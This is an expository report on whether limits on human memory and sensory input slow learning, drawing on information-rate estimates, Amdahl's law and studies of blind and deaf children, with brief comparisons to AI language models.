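# Do limits on memory and sensory input slow human learning, and would removing them speed the growth of intelligence?

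## What would it mean for memory or input to limit learning?

Learning means taking in information, keeping some of it and becoming able to do new things. It takes humans a long time. Schooling lasts a decade or more, and adults forget much of what they passed exams in. A popular explanation is that people take in information slowly and lose most of it. This suggests that a person with faster input, or with a memory that never failed, would be far more intelligent. Some researchers who work on brain implants make similar arguments, and so do some people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI), since computers can read and store vastly more than people can.

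The idea that removing limits on memory and sensory input would speed the growth of intelligence is plausible, but it conflates knowing more, learning faster and reasoning better. A learner can improve in one of these without improving in the others.

### One fact, from the page to a new problem

A student reads in a biology textbook that when an animal doubles in length and keeps its shape, its surface area grows fourfold and its volume eightfold. Weeks later, an examiner asks her why crushed ice melts faster than a single block of the same weight. The textbook fact explains this, because smaller pieces have more surface area for their volume. But a lot has to go right between her reading that fact and using it to answer the question.

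Light from the page first has to reach the student's eyes. Scientists measure information in bits. A bit is the information a person gains by ruling out one of two equally likely possibilities. The result of a fair coin toss is one bit, and the right answer among eight equally likely ones is three, since it takes three halvings to get from eight to one. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (Finley, 2025) describes a sensory memory that briefly holds a complete copy of everything coming in, for some hundreds of milliseconds in the case of vision. Attention passes on a small part of that copy, and the rest decays. Her eyes therefore receive far more bits than she ever acts on.

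The part that gets through enters working memory, the few items a person can hold in mind and manipulate at once. According to Finley, working memory holds about four chunks, and holds them for fifteen to twenty seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing. A chunk is a group of things that the person can treat as one. Reading Rockets' *How Knowledge Helps*, an article for teachers, gives an example with sixteen letters. Most people can hold only about seven of them after one reading, but the same letters are much easier to hold when they are grouped as CNN, FBI, CBS, CIA and NCAA, provided the reader already knows those abbreviations. Similarly, a student who understands surfaces and volumes well can hold the rule about animals as two or three chunks, while a classmate who understands both less well has to hold the separate words.

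If learning succeeds, the rule then enters long-term memory, which holds information for minutes to decades, whether or not the person can bring it to mind. According to Finley, the brain stores this information through lasting changes in the strength of connections between neurons, spread widely over its outer layer.

Recall is bringing stored information to mind when it is wanted. The review *State-Dependent Memory* (2018) distinguishes two ways it can fail: the stored information has degraded, or it is intact but the person cannot retrieve it. Umanath, Coane and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological validity of don't remember and don't know*, make the same distinction between unavailable memories and inaccessible ones, such as a name that will not come to mind. More durable storage would therefore not help a student who cannot retrieve what she has stored, nor would better retrieval help if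 the information were gone.

Now suppose she can recite the rule. She may still get the question wrong, since it mentions neither animals nor lengths. *How Knowledge Helps* illustrates this with two puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves three rings between three pegs and may never put a larger ring on a smaller one. In the other puzzle, a host and two guests at a tea ceremony pass three tasks of different rank among themselves under elaborate rules of courtesy. The puzzles have the same structure, with people in place of pegs and tasks in place of rings. Yet someone can solve the first and moments later fail to notice that the same solution works for the second, even though it is still fresh in her memory.

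Coping with such cases takes general intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems across many fields. It is distinct from knowledge, but the two are connected. *How Knowledge Helps* argues that students become smarter as they accumulate knowledge, partly because people with more experience in a field get better at spotting analogies there. That argument is about knowledge within a field, however, and general intelligence has to work outside the fields a person knows well.

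### The same terms for machines

Experimenters cannot double a student's memory without changing anything else about her, but they can do something close to this with a computer program, which is why this report also considers machines. The most relevant programs are language models, which learn by predicting text and power today's chatbots. Their developers measure training data in tokens. A token may be a word, a punctuation mark or a meaningful part of a word (Frank, 2023). A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A parameter is loosely comparable to the strength of a synapse, a connection between two neurons. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run the model.

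Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), offers it as one definition of intelligence. That goes further than the term's plain meaning, which covers how efficiently someone learns but not how well they reason afterwards. But the concept is useful for people too. Roughly, a student's rate of learning is the number of pages she reads per hour multiplied by what she learns from each page. Faster input increases the number of pages but not what she learns from each one, which it may well reduce.

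### Three claims in one

The idea that better memory or faster input would make people much more intelligent contains three claims. The slowness claim is that human learning is slow mainly because recall is poor and input is narrow. The intelligence claim is that removing those limits would raise general intelligence sharply. The feedback claim is that this gain would then speed further growth in intelligence.

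*Beyond fiber electronics* (2025) argues that learning through the senses and by repetition is slow, and that a lifetime of it yields very little knowledge compared with what there is to know. It proposes an implanted "electronic brain" that would form new circuits with the biological one. Martins and colleagues go further in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (2019). They imagine tiny robots in the brain that make learning "practically instantaneous and nearly perfect", but concede that injected facts may not turn into understanding or creativity.

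With that concession, they accept that the limits slow learning but leave open whether removing them would speed the growth of intelligence. The two positions are consistent. If the student had an implant that loaded the whole textbook in a second and never lost a line, she would learn faster and know more than her classmates. But she might still not recognize that the rule about animals also applies to a glass of crushed ice, as the person stuck on the tea ceremony shows.

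The intelligence claim can also hold without the feedback claim. Suppose the implant does make the student much better at unfamiliar problems. She will then stay at her new level unless she, or somebody like her, uses the extra ability to build a better implant. Even then, growth may peter out. If the first implant adds 20 points on some scale of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never passes 40. Growth speeds up only if the gain per year rises from one round to the next. Forecasters need to show the same for AI systems that improve AI software, for example by developing the more sample-efficient learning algorithm that Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* describes.

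The slowness claim could also be half right, since memory might hold people back where input does not, or the reverse. Other limits might also be responsible. Finley calls the small capacity of working memory the major bottleneck of human thought. Working memory lies between sensory input and long-term recall, and facts and skills have to pass through it before anyone can learn them, according to *How Is Working Memory Training Likely to Influence Academic Performance?* (2017). Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces the character of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. A person has less than a million hours to learn, one brain with fixed processing power, and no way to copy its contents into another brain. Narrow input is closely related to the limit on communication, but poor recall is not on Griffiths's list.

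### How to find a bottleneck

A limit is the bottleneck in a process if relaxing it, with all else fixed, raises the final output more than relaxing any other limit would. One can find it by relaxing each limit in turn while holding the others at their original levels, and comparing the changes in output.

Speeding up the busiest stage of a process may not speed up the whole. In *Coz*, Curtsinger and Berger (2015) give the example of a program that draws an animation while it downloads a file. The animation runs for as long as the download does, so it accounts for much of the recorded running time, but drawing it faster would not make the file arrive any sooner. Their tool, Coz, tests the effect of making a chosen line of code faster. It can't speed up the line itself, so whenever that line runs, it pauses everything else running at the same time. This makes the line faster relative to the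 rest, and Coz can then calculate how much the whole program would gain.

Nobody can change a student's memory or senses while holding everything else about the student fixed. Psychologists instead study people who lack a sense or have an exceptional memory, but other things usually change in these people too. A person who loses her sight, for example, gets a lot of practice at using her ears. Human cases are therefore weaker evidence than experiments on a program or a machine, where the experimenter controls every part.

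### The arithmetic of a single improvement

For a process whose stages follow one another, a simple formula gives the benefit of speeding up one stage. Computer scientists call it Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument about computers with many processors in 1967. Call the original time for the whole job 1. Let p be the share of that time that the improved stage takes, and s the number of times faster that stage becomes. The other stages still take 1 − p. The improved stage now takes p/s. The new total is the sum of the two, and dividing the old time by the new one gives

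speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

The speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. Hill and Marty (2007) sum up this limit in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* by warning that the aspects you ignore also limit speed-up. Ten years later, in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, they gave the example of a program that spends 75 percent of its time in one function. Even if that function became instant, the program would run at most four times faster.

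Suppose the student spends ten hours on a chapter, with two hours for taking in the material and eight for puzzling over it, doing exercises and going back to what she has forgotten. These figures are invented, but the same calculation works with any others. If she read twice as fast, she would save one hour and finish the chapter 1.11 times as fast. If she took in the text instantly, she would save two hours and finish 1.25 times as fast, which is the most that faster intake could achieve.

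| Share of study time in the improved stage | Stage twice as fast | Stage ten times as fast | Stage instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 3.08 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

Instant intake would make study ten times faster only if students now spend nine-tenths of their study time just taking in material.

The formula also works for a stage that gets slower. If the student reads at a tenth of her old speed, her two hours of reading become twenty, and the chapter takes 28 hours instead of ten. Losing most of her input nearly triples her study time, while unlimited input would cut it by only a fifth. The harm from losing something therefore doesn't show that having more of it would help as much.

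### Where the formula gives the wrong answer

Amdahl's law assumes that stages run one after another, but in a real learner they often overlap. A student's eyes move along one line while she is still working out the line before. If the working out is the slower of the two, moving her eyes faster won't help, however much of the time they are busy. Curtsinger and Berger illustrate this with a small program that runs two tasks side by side, one taking about 6.7 seconds and the other about 6.4. Deleting the longer task saves only 4.5 percent of the running time, because the program still has to finish the other, and deleting the shorter one saves nothing. A programmer who applied Amdahl's law to a conventional record of running times would expect deleting either task to double the speed, because the record assigns each roughly half of the total. Deleting both would save nearly all the running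 time, so testing one limit at a time can miss a pair of limits that matter jointly.

For better memory, the formula errs in the opposite direction and probably understates the gain. Suppose the student spends four of her ten hours relearning what she has forgotten. Perfect recall would remove those four hours and, by the formula, make her 1.67 times faster. But it would probably shorten the other six hours too, which the formula assumes stay the same. Each term she remembers helps her form chunks and frees working memory for the argument on the page, and new facts are easier to remember when they connect with old ones. *How Knowledge Helps* describes this as the rich getting richer. If those six hours shrank to five, she would be twice as fast, and the next chapter might go better still. This feedback loop within a single learner is the best reason to expect more from recall than the formula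 predicts, but it compounds only her knowledge and the ease of learning more in the same field.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that the law fixes the size of the job, whereas people who get a more powerful computer generally take on a bigger one. Gustafson proposed holding the time constant and measuring how much more work gets done. By that measure, a student who still studies for ten hours, but whose two hours of intake become ten times as productive, gets through 2.8 times the work rather than 1.22 times. This calculation suits a physical simulation, where loading the program takes no longer when the problem grows, but it overstates the student's gain. Ten times as many pages bring more ideas to work through and more exercises to do, unless she practises little of what she reads.

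This arithmetic concerns time, so it is relevant to the claim that these limits slow learning but barely relevant to the claim that removing them would speed the growth of intelligence. A student who finishes the course in half the time may be no better at answering the question about the ice. To find out whether she reasons better, an experimenter would have to relax the limit and then give her problems of a kind she has never seen.

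## How fast can a person take in information?

The student with the biology textbook sees far more than she uses. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate the sensory rate, the bits per second that sense organs or sensory nerves can carry, at about a billion. They estimate information throughput, the bits per second that a person demonstrably uses in behaviour, at about ten. Neith recounts in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that they searched studies, popular articles and world records for tasks in which someone had timed people. They ran no new experiments.

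If the gap is anywhere near that size, the eyes and ears are unlikely to be the bottleneck in learning. But both numbers depend heavily on what one counts.

### From keystrokes to bits

Zheng and Meister measure throughput by how many different things a person might do in the next second and how likely each one is. They count only the differences that matter to the task. For a typist copying out a manuscript, they count the choice of key but treat hitting it slightly harder or a millisecond later as noise, because the text stays the same.

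An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second, and a word is about five characters long. A choice among thirty equally likely keys would be worth nearly five bits, but English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character of English carries only about one bit. The typist's throughput is therefore

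2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Most people are slower. The New York Times (2024) describes a study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, or a little over four bits per second.

Typing might be slow only because fingers move slowly. Memory contests avoid this problem because they separate taking in information from reporting it. In "speed cards", a contestant looks through a shuffled deck for as long as she likes and has to recall the exact order, starting five minutes after she first saw it. A deck of 52 cards has about 2^226 possible orders, so the exact order contains about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder looked for 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded inspects it for about 5.5 seconds and takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. Such contestants spend about as long inspecting the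 cube as turning it. If slow hands were limiting them, the turning would take much longer.

Zheng and Meister collect a dozen such rates:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes (world record) | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10, or nearly 17 at the height of a battle |
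| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards (2018 record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognizing objects in a brief display | 30–50 |

Most of these rates lie between 5 and 18 bits per second, but those for reading, speaking and recognizing objects are three to five times the headline figure. All three are probably too high. The speech figure counts much of the redundancy in language as information. When Zheng and Meister count one bit per character for someone listening to a talk, they get 13 bits per second, so the method of counting alone can change the result threefold. For object recognition, viewers saw sixteen drawings for half a second, and most viewers named two. If each name is a choice among a thousand nouns, that makes 20 bits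 in half a second, or 40 per second. But the drawings lingered in sensory memory after they disappeared, so the viewers had more than half a second to recognize them.

Reading matters most to a student. The estimate of its rate comes from eye movements. The eye rests on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters, which gives 28 to 45 bits per second at one bit per letter. Zheng and Meister also write that speed readers triple their rate to 700 words a minute, which would put ordinary reading closer to 20 bits per second. More importantly, a typist's mistakes all show up on the page, but nobody checks that a reader has used every letter. The reading figure measures how much text a person gets through with ordinary comprehension, and they could later act on only part of it.

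The headline figure should therefore be read as a range of 5 to 50 bits per second. The range hardly affects the comparison with the senses, because the ratio would still be more than 20 million to one at 50 bits per second, but it does matter for estimates of study time. A page of 2,000 characters takes over three minutes at 10 bits per second and about a minute at the reading rates in the table.

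### Where the visual signal narrows

The billion bits per second come almost entirely from the eye's cones, the light-sensitive cells that people rely on in daylight. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts, with random fluctuations of about one millivolt, so it has roughly 100 distinguishable levels, or nearly seven bits. With a bandwidth of 20 hertz, the voltage can take 40 independent values a second, which gives about 270 bits per second. One eye has six million cones, and together they could carry about 1.6 billion bits per second.

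The retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, compresses this signal before sending it down the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Strong stimuli can make each fibre fire an average of 50 electrical pulses, or spikes, per second, and each spike carries about two bits. Multiplying these gives 100 megabits (million bits) per second, which Zheng and Meister treat as an upper limit.

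Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) arrived at a figure about ten times lower in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*. They recorded from guinea pig retinas while playing videos that imitated natural motion, such as a moving object or the sweep of the scene when the eye jumps. Each type of cell averaged between 6 and 13 bits per second. At those rates, the roughly 100,000 fibres of the guinea pig's optic nerve would carry about 875,000 bits per second, and a human optic nerve, which has ten times as many fibres, would carry about 10 million.

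The two estimates differ mainly because one is the nerve's capacity and the other is how much it carries in ordinary viewing. In natural scenes, neighbouring points look alike, as do successive moments, and the guinea pig cells fired only about three to ten times a second on average. Their information rates were also lower than in earlier experiments with visual static, which lacks these regularities. Even 10 megabits may be too high, because Koch and colleagues added up the cells' rates as if their signals were independent, but neighbouring cells partly repeat each other.

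The retina therefore reduces the signal by a factor of between 16 and 160. Most of the reduction comes later, between the optic nerve and behaviour, where the rate falls from at least several million bits per second to at most a few tens.

It is only partly clear where in the brain this selection happens. One candidate is the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals directly from the retina. According to Zheng and Meister, neurons in its upper layers respond to fine visual detail, while those in its lower layers represent targets for action, such as the next place to look. Selection also comes early in hearing. At a noisy party, the brain picks out one speaker before it has divided the sound into words.

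### Why thought might be so slow

People do one demanding thing at a time. Someone who has to respond to two signals in quick succession responds late to the second, a delay called the psychological refractory period. The same limit appears in tasks that involve no movement. Chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a huge advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the rates of thought and sensory input would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at ten bits per second. The total would be 10,000 bits per second, still 100,000 times less than the senses gather.

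Experimenters have measured the delay and the one-at-a-time limit directly, but they don't know what causes them. Psychologists often write that tasks compete for a limited resource in the brain, but Meister objects in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that nobody has specified what that resource is. A shortage of neurons seems unlikely, because a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces much of what monkeys do in simple decision experiments, and the human prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, has about a billion.

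Zheng and Meister favour an evolutionary explanation for why people think about only one thing at a time. The first nervous systems probably steered small sea creatures towards food and away from danger. An animal can take only one path at a time, so it gains nothing from working on several at once. Zheng and Meister suggest that human thought is navigation through a space of ideas and has inherited the same restriction. As evidence they point to memory champions, who typically memorise items by imagining a walk through a familiar neighbourhood and leaving the items along the route. This fits the explanation, but it could equally show only that people have good memories for places. The explanation also doesn't cover how the restriction works in a modern brain with billions of neurons.

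Brain volume varies several thousandfold among mammals, yet the rhythms of brain activity have barely changed. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, conjectures that this is because brains have to keep time with muscles, which work at similar speeds in all mammals. If so, a stream of intentions running orders of magnitude faster than the body would need a kind of timing that no brain has evolved. To explain the billion neurons, Meister and Zheng also suggest that much of the prefrontal cortex may serve to switch between the different ten bits a person needs from moment to moment, as when a driver glances from mirror to road to speedometer. No experiment has yet tested this idea.

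### Photographic memory and the richness of a scene

There is only weak evidence that anyone has a photographic memory, which would be an obvious counterexample. People who had one would win every memory contest, but the champions work at the rates in the table. Zheng and Meister discuss an artist who drew a detailed cityscape after a 45-minute helicopter flight. If he had placed 1,000 buildings correctly, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he would have taken in 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about four bits per second.

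They find one report harder to dismiss. In 1970, researchers described a woman who could apparently combine a pattern of 10,000 random dots shown to one eye with another shown to the other eye on a different day. She had looked at each pattern for two minutes, which would mean she took in nearly 100 bits per second. But no supporting reports followed, and even if the finding were correct, it would close very little of the many-millionfold gap.

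Vision is sharp only within a few degrees of the point where the eyes are looking. Most people feel that they see a whole scene in sharp detail, partly because they find detail wherever they look. But that doesn't fully explain the feeling. *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception* describes how people who see a crowded display can report much more of it if a cue, immediately after it vanishes, tells them which part to report. The extra detail comes from sensory memory, and researchers disagree about whether viewers consciously experience all of it. This information gets past the eye before it is lost, which is the important point for learning.

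### Balance and walking

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, raised a more serious objection in the New York Times article. He said that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". In 2025, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski published a critique in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites it as an example of opposition to the estimate.

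In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of the brain-implant company Paradromics estimates how much information it takes to describe a person's posture as it changes. He takes 14 groups of joints, gives each one ten possible positions and records them ten times a second, which comes to about 465 bits per second. The person's actual throughput must be lower, because joints move together in familiar patterns, which makes many of the combinations predictable, and some of the movement is noise. In tests of deliberate movement, the rates are low again. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing with an ordinary mouse reached between 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second.

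Still, Sauerbrei is right about the definition, because a person who catches herself after a stumble has used sensory information in behaviour, whether or not she noticed it. Jiang describes the ten bits per second as the rate of high-level choices, while the body, the spinal cord and practised routines handle the rest. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn, but each turn also involves much grip, touch and correction that the estimate leaves out. So ten bits per second describes deliberate tasks. The total throughput of a moving person is higher, but nobody has measured well how much higher.

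How much this omission matters depends on what someone is learning. A person learning to ride a bicycle feels and corrects errors using many of the signals that the estimate omits. But a student trying to understand a chapter on surfaces and volumes has to think deliberately, and Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for deliberate thought. He calls the argument about conscious tasks and memories "pretty airtight".

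### Learning without noticing

The brain might also learn from sensory input that never reaches awareness. Zheng and Meister answer this with a calculation about kittens. Experimenters raised kittens in surroundings painted with vertical stripes, and the wiring of the animals' visual cortex changed to some extent. Normally, edges at all angles across 180 degrees are about equally common. In the striped surroundings the kittens saw only a range of about 40 degrees, even allowing for tilts of the head. If a kitten's brain learned this perfectly, it gained

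log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits.

They argue that other regularities of natural scenes also amount to just a few bits, because they are the same everywhere in the visual field, so the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each point.

The calculation gives a low estimate because it measures only how much better the kitten can predict the angle of the next edge. Recording the position and width of the range of angles, each to the nearest degree, would take about 15 bits. That is still very little information, but the example is very simple, with a single property that holds across the whole scene. People also learn to recognize thousands of particular faces, as well as voices, streets and kinds of bird.

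By a rough calculation, singling out one face among eight billion takes 33 bits, so somebody who knows 5,000 faces that well has learned at least 165,000 bits. Two bits is therefore a poor guide to perceptual learning in general. Yet learning these faces doesn't exceed the speed limit either. Learning a new face in three seconds would take 11 bits per second, and the average rate over twenty years is negligible.

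What the calculation leaves out is the general knowledge of faces that allows a person to recognize a friend from the side or in bad light. Nobody knows how many bits that takes. It could be a great many without exceeding the limit, since twenty years of waking life at ten bits per second allow for about four billion. (Zheng and Meister use the same reasoning to put a ceiling on what a person can store in a lifetime.)

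In Neith's article, Meister concedes that the estimate covers mostly conscious processing, and says he knows of no case of faster unconscious learning. But few people have tried to measure the rate of unconscious learning in bits per second. According to *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, the limits of unconscious influence on behaviour are still unknown. Many experiments have found no such influence, but some may have hidden the stimulus too well for it to have any effect.

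The argument also has a gap, because learning could require a rich sensory stream even though the learner keeps very little of it. The kittens may have kept only two bits about angles, but they got them from an enormous number of images, and a kitten that received just ten bits per second from its eyes might never have learned to see normally.

### Would a wider channel help?

In deliberate learning, the bottleneck comes after the senses. If the student's eyes sent twice as much to her brain and nothing else changed, she would most likely discard the extra. Angle, whose company builds high-bandwidth implants and who therefore has a reason to argue otherwise, agrees that more sensory input is unlikely to raise cognitive throughput.

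Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can get around this limit. The evidence doesn't settle whether he is right, because all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies. Jiang also points out that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist without showing up in behaviour. Nobody has found one so far.

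A student can still learn faster at the same number of bits per second if she learns more from each bit. The typist reaches ten characters a second only because she knows English, and she is much slower when she copies random letters. Prior knowledge probably speeds up reading in a similar way. It helps a student form chunks and also lets her predict much of each sentence, so she has less new information to take in and finishes the page sooner.

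## Do people learn more when more comes in, and less when less does?

If the senses deliver millions of times more information than a person uses, losing some of it should do a learner little harm, and adding more should do little good. Researchers can check both predictions by studying people who are born without sight or hearing, who speed up what they read or listen to, or who get an extra year of school because of the month they were born in. In each case, though, other things change along with the input.

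### Growing up without sight

By the usual estimate, the senses take in a billion bits per second, almost all of it through the eyes. A child born blind therefore receives only a small fraction of the usual sensory data. If intelligence grew in proportion to that data, she would develop hardly any.

Rindermann, Ackermann and te Nijenhuis (2020), in *Does Blindness Boost Working Memory?*, compared 249 children aged 6 to 16 in South Africa and Austria. They used two parts of a standard intelligence test, on which the average child scores 100 and about two-thirds of children score between 85 and 115. The working memory part uses spoken tasks, such as repeating digits backwards. The verbal comprehension part tests vocabulary, everyday knowledge and saying what two things have in common.

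| Group | Working memory | Verbal comprehension | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind (64 children) | 119 | 83 | 101 |
| Visually impaired (89) | 108 | 83 | 95 |
| Sighted (96) | 105 | 95 | 100 |

The blind and sighted children have nearly the same average only because the blind children's large advantage in working memory cancels their large deficit in verbal scores. A blind child can't glance back at a page or a diagram, so she has to keep more in her head, and years of this may train her working memory. The unused visual areas of her brain may also take on other tasks. Rindermann and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. They had predicted the lower verbal scores, because blind children have less access to print and pictures and so pick up less general knowledge.

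The verbal deficit is not clear evidence that less input means less knowledge, because the visually impaired children, who could see something, had the same deficit as the blind children. If the amount of visual data were responsible, they should have scored between the blind and sighted children. The way families and schools respond to poor sight may matter more than how much the child sees.

The average also leaves out every puzzle made of shapes, since a blind child could not attempt them, so it isn't a full IQ. And the blind children attended special schools, which may have made up for some of what they missed.

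Younger blind children are often behind sighted children. In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, 36 children born blind averaged 32 months old, while sighted children who produced the same number of words averaged 24. The systematic review *Language and communication development in preschool children with visual impairment* describes language developing in the same pattern as in sighted children but more slowly. *Moral and cognitive reasoning features in congenitally blind children* (Markoulis, 1988) found a lag in reasoning between the ages of 6 and 12. According to the review *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, blind children also tend to be late in passing tests of whether they understand what other people know, although some of those tests ask what another person can see.

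The results for adults are different. *Enhanced verbal abilities in the congenitally blind* (Occelli, Lacey and colleagues, 2017) compared adults born blind with sighted adults of the same age and education. The blind group did better on every verbal task and about equally well on the spatial ones. These were not the same people as the children in the other studies, and matching for education leaves out anyone whose blindness cut their schooling short. Still, the results fit a delay in blind children's learning better than a permanent limit, at least when the children get a good education.

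### Deafness with and without language

Comparing deaf children can help separate the effects of losing a sense from the effects of losing language. A deaf child whose parents sign gets a complete language by sight from birth. But more than 90 percent of deaf children have hearing parents, most of whom don't sign. Hearing aids and cochlear implants (devices that stimulate the hearing nerve directly) give only partial access to speech. Two equally deaf children can therefore have had very different access to language.

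*Deaf children's non-verbal working memory is impacted by their language experience* (Marshall, Jones and colleagues, 2015) compared such children in Britain with hearing children, all aged 6 to 11. In the reasoning test, children chose the missing piece of a pattern. The average score for a child's age is 50, and about two-thirds of children score between 40 and 60. In the memory test, they picked the odd shape out of each set of three, then had to point to where all the odd shapes had been. The memory and vocabulary figures below allow for differences in age and reasoning.

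| Group | Reasoning | Memory for odd shapes (out of 24) | Vocabulary (out of 155) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf, signing from birth (8 children) | 62 | 10.4 | 76 |
| Deaf, signing later (19) | 48 | 8.4 | 60 |
| Hearing (28) | 56 | 12.1 | 92 |

The later signers scored reliably below the hearing children on this memory test and on another, tapping blocks in reverse order, but the children who had signed from birth did not. If deafness itself harmed working memory, both deaf groups should have scored lower.

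But the crucial group had only eight children, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between them and the hearing children. Their memory score did fall between those of the other two groups. The later signers' reasoning was also close to the norm for their age, and looks low mainly because the other groups scored above average.

Children of deaf parents may have a further advantage, because inherited deafness carries less risk of neurological problems than deafness caused by, say, meningitis. Reesman, Day and colleagues (2014), in *Review of Intellectual Assessment Measures for Children Who Are Deaf*, report that about half of deaf and hard-of-hearing pupils in American special education have another disability. Marshall and colleagues left out children with known learning difficulties, which reduces this advantage but may not remove it.

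Larger studies have had similar results. Henner, Caldwell-Harris and colleagues (2016), in *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*, tested more than 600 pupils at American schools for the deaf. Pupils who had entered their school later tended to do worse at judging signed sentences and completing analogies in sign, and those who entered after the age of 12 generally scored lowest. Pupils with a deaf parent did better at every age. However, many pupils transfer to these schools because they are failing elsewhere, so late entry is partly a result of their difficulties and not only a cause. Because the analogies were in sign language, it is also hard to tell how much of the gap reflects reasoning rather than skill in sign language.

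A British study got around part of this problem. Cormier, Schembri and colleagues (2012), in *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers*, allowed for non-verbal IQ and found that deaf people judged grammar less accurately the later they had learned to sign, but only up to about age eight. Those who learned after that age seem to have already had English as a first language and to have built their signing on it. So a child needs some complete language early, whether she hears it or sees it. When a first language comes very late, some abilities, such as handling complex sentences, may be lost for good, according to the review *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals*.

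It is less clear how far the harm spreads beyond language. In *Nonverbal Executive Function is Mediated by Language*, a study of about 230 children, the deaf children knew fewer words than the hearing ones (64 against 87 on the vocabulary test) and did worse on working memory, even after the researchers allowed for non-verbal intelligence and mental speed. Marshall and colleagues also found that children with larger vocabularies had better working memories. But a good working memory also helps a child learn words, so either could be influencing the other.

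Much of the data in Braden's *Deafness, Deprivation, and IQ*, then the largest collection on deaf people, suggests that deafness has little or no effect on non-verbal intelligence. Results for children with cochlear implants are mixed. In *Implicit learning of non-verbal regularities by deaf children with cochlear implants*, the children with implants all scored in the normal range but well below the hearing group, while *Speech-in-Noise Perception in Children With Cochlear Implants* reports no significant difference.

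Deaf students' school results also vary widely, and their literacy varies more than that of the general population. NWEA, an American organization that produces school tests, acknowledges that deaf students lag behind as a group but calls it a myth that their reading stops at the level of a ten-year-old. It attributes the delays to inaccessible classrooms and a shortage of trained teachers, among other barriers, so limited access to language is again the likely cause.

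### People who can neither see nor hear

Deafblind people should provide the hardest test of whether people can learn well with less sensory input. Helen Keller, the best-known example, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, but she learned language through finger-spelling in her palm and graduated from Radcliffe College. However, she is one exceptional case, and she had already seen and heard for a year and a half.

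There is very little systematic evidence. Skei, Skei and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Cognitive potential of children and adolescents with CHARGE syndrome and deafblindness* that specialists had assumed, without supporting data, that deafblind people have the same cognitive potential as others. They studied 15 young people with CHARGE, a genetic syndrome that can affect movement and many organs besides the eyes and ears, so a low score could have causes unrelated to sensory input.

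Most deafblind people have had one of the two senses for much of their lives. About half of those in the United States have Usher syndrome, and most people with Usher syndrome keep useful central vision until around the age of 40, according to *Outcomes of cochlear implantation in Usher syndrome*. That review describes their intellect as typically unaffected, but in *Children with Usher syndrome*, four of 26 children had an intellectual disability. The few people who have had neither sense since birth would be the most informative, but nobody has good test scores for them.

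### Is bulk sensory data what makes people intelligent?

Several writers on AI use this evidence to argue that human intelligence doesn't come from the volume of sensory data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the billions of tokens' worth of sights and sounds in a normal childhood can't be its source. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues similarly in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024). He points out that most sensory data is redundant, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. He also writes that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about problems that require little knowledge. He argues that they couldn't have normal fluid intelligence if raw bandwidth were critical.

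The argument is strong for blindness. Blind children miss nearly all the sensory data that sighted children receive, yet score about as well overall. But this shows only that people can do without most of the data, since blind children still hear, touch, move and talk to people who can see. Their remaining senses deliver far more than the ten or so bits per second that they can act on. No study has found otherwise healthy children whose total input fell below what they could use.

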